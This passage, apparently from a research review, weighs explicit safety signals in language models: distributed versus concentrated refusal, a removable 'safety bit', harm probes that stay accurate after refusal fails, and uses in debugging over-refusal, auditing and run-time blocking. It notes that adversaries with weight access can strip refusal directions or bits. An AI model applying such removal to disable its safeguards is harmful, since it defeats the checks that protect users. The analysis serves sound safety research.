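The opposite approach is to make refusal depend on many parts of the model, so that damage to one part does little harm. Nguyen and colleagues include this among their goals for safety training. They cite earlier work that traced safety in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, and treat such concentration as a weakness. A single bit with full control over refusals would be an extreme case. Feng and colleagues themselves criticise refusal directions because an adversary could remove them, and an adversary with access to the weights could also remove a bit.

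The three-way trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues propose implies that distributed refusal is harder to correct with small edits, but it may still be readable. Anthropic's screening probe reads every layer of Claude, so one score can summarise information from across the network. A developer could leave refusal distributed and add a signal that only reports on it. Disabling that signal would leave the refusals intact, so it would not be a single point of failure.

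A signal that only reports harm, without controlling refusal, could stay active after refusal has failed, just as a lamp wired in parallel with a brake can stay lit after the brake has failed. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a harm probe's continued accuracy did not guarantee that the model still refused. Developers would therefore have to keep checking that such a signal still matches the model's behaviour, though it is safer to add than one that controls refusal. They can test a controlling signal by changing it, but attackers can also target it.

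### What the case supports for each use

Debugging over-refusal is the best-supported use of an explicit safety signal. A developer investigating a particular refusal can set the signal to "safe" and see whether the model still refuses. Errors in the signal matter less here because the developer can read the request and check. Access to the signal is also a small concern, since the work can happen on a test copy. But a signal added after training explains only the modified model's refusals. To debug the original model, a developer would do better to start with a harm score like Zhao and colleagues' and then reword the request.

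An auditor needs a signal that accounts for all refusals and stays accurate even when the developer would benefit from a more favourable reading. The safety bit has not met the first condition, and no experiment has tested whether it meets the second. An auditor could still treat the bit as an unverified claim and check it by changing its value and counting how often the answer follows, and by comparing it with a probe that the developer has never used in training. Frequent mismatches would be a useful warning, but finding few would not rule out a second safety judgement that the model makes only on unfamiliar requests.

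For **run-time intervention**, an operator needs the intervention to work but doesn't need to know why the model made its judgement. Setting the safety bit to "unsafe" stopped every answer on XSTest. But a separate classifier can also block answers without reducing the main model's mathematical ability, and it can keep checking while the model writes. The premise that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is therefore false for the current Safe Transformer in this use. It could hold for refusal tokens, which let an operator adjust the refusal rate with little downside, if occasional mismatches between token and answer are acceptable.

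**Appeals by users** depend least on a binary signal. A user whose request was refused learns almost nothing more from an "unsafe" label, and a human reviewer can overturn the refusal without it. A category would be more useful. If the system showed that it had classed a question about Python as violence, the user could reply that Python is a programming language. This works only if the category matches what led to the refusal, since otherwise the user would be arguing against the wrong reason. Disagreement over what should be refused also matters most for appeals, because many would be about whether the policy is right, which inspecting the model cannot settle.
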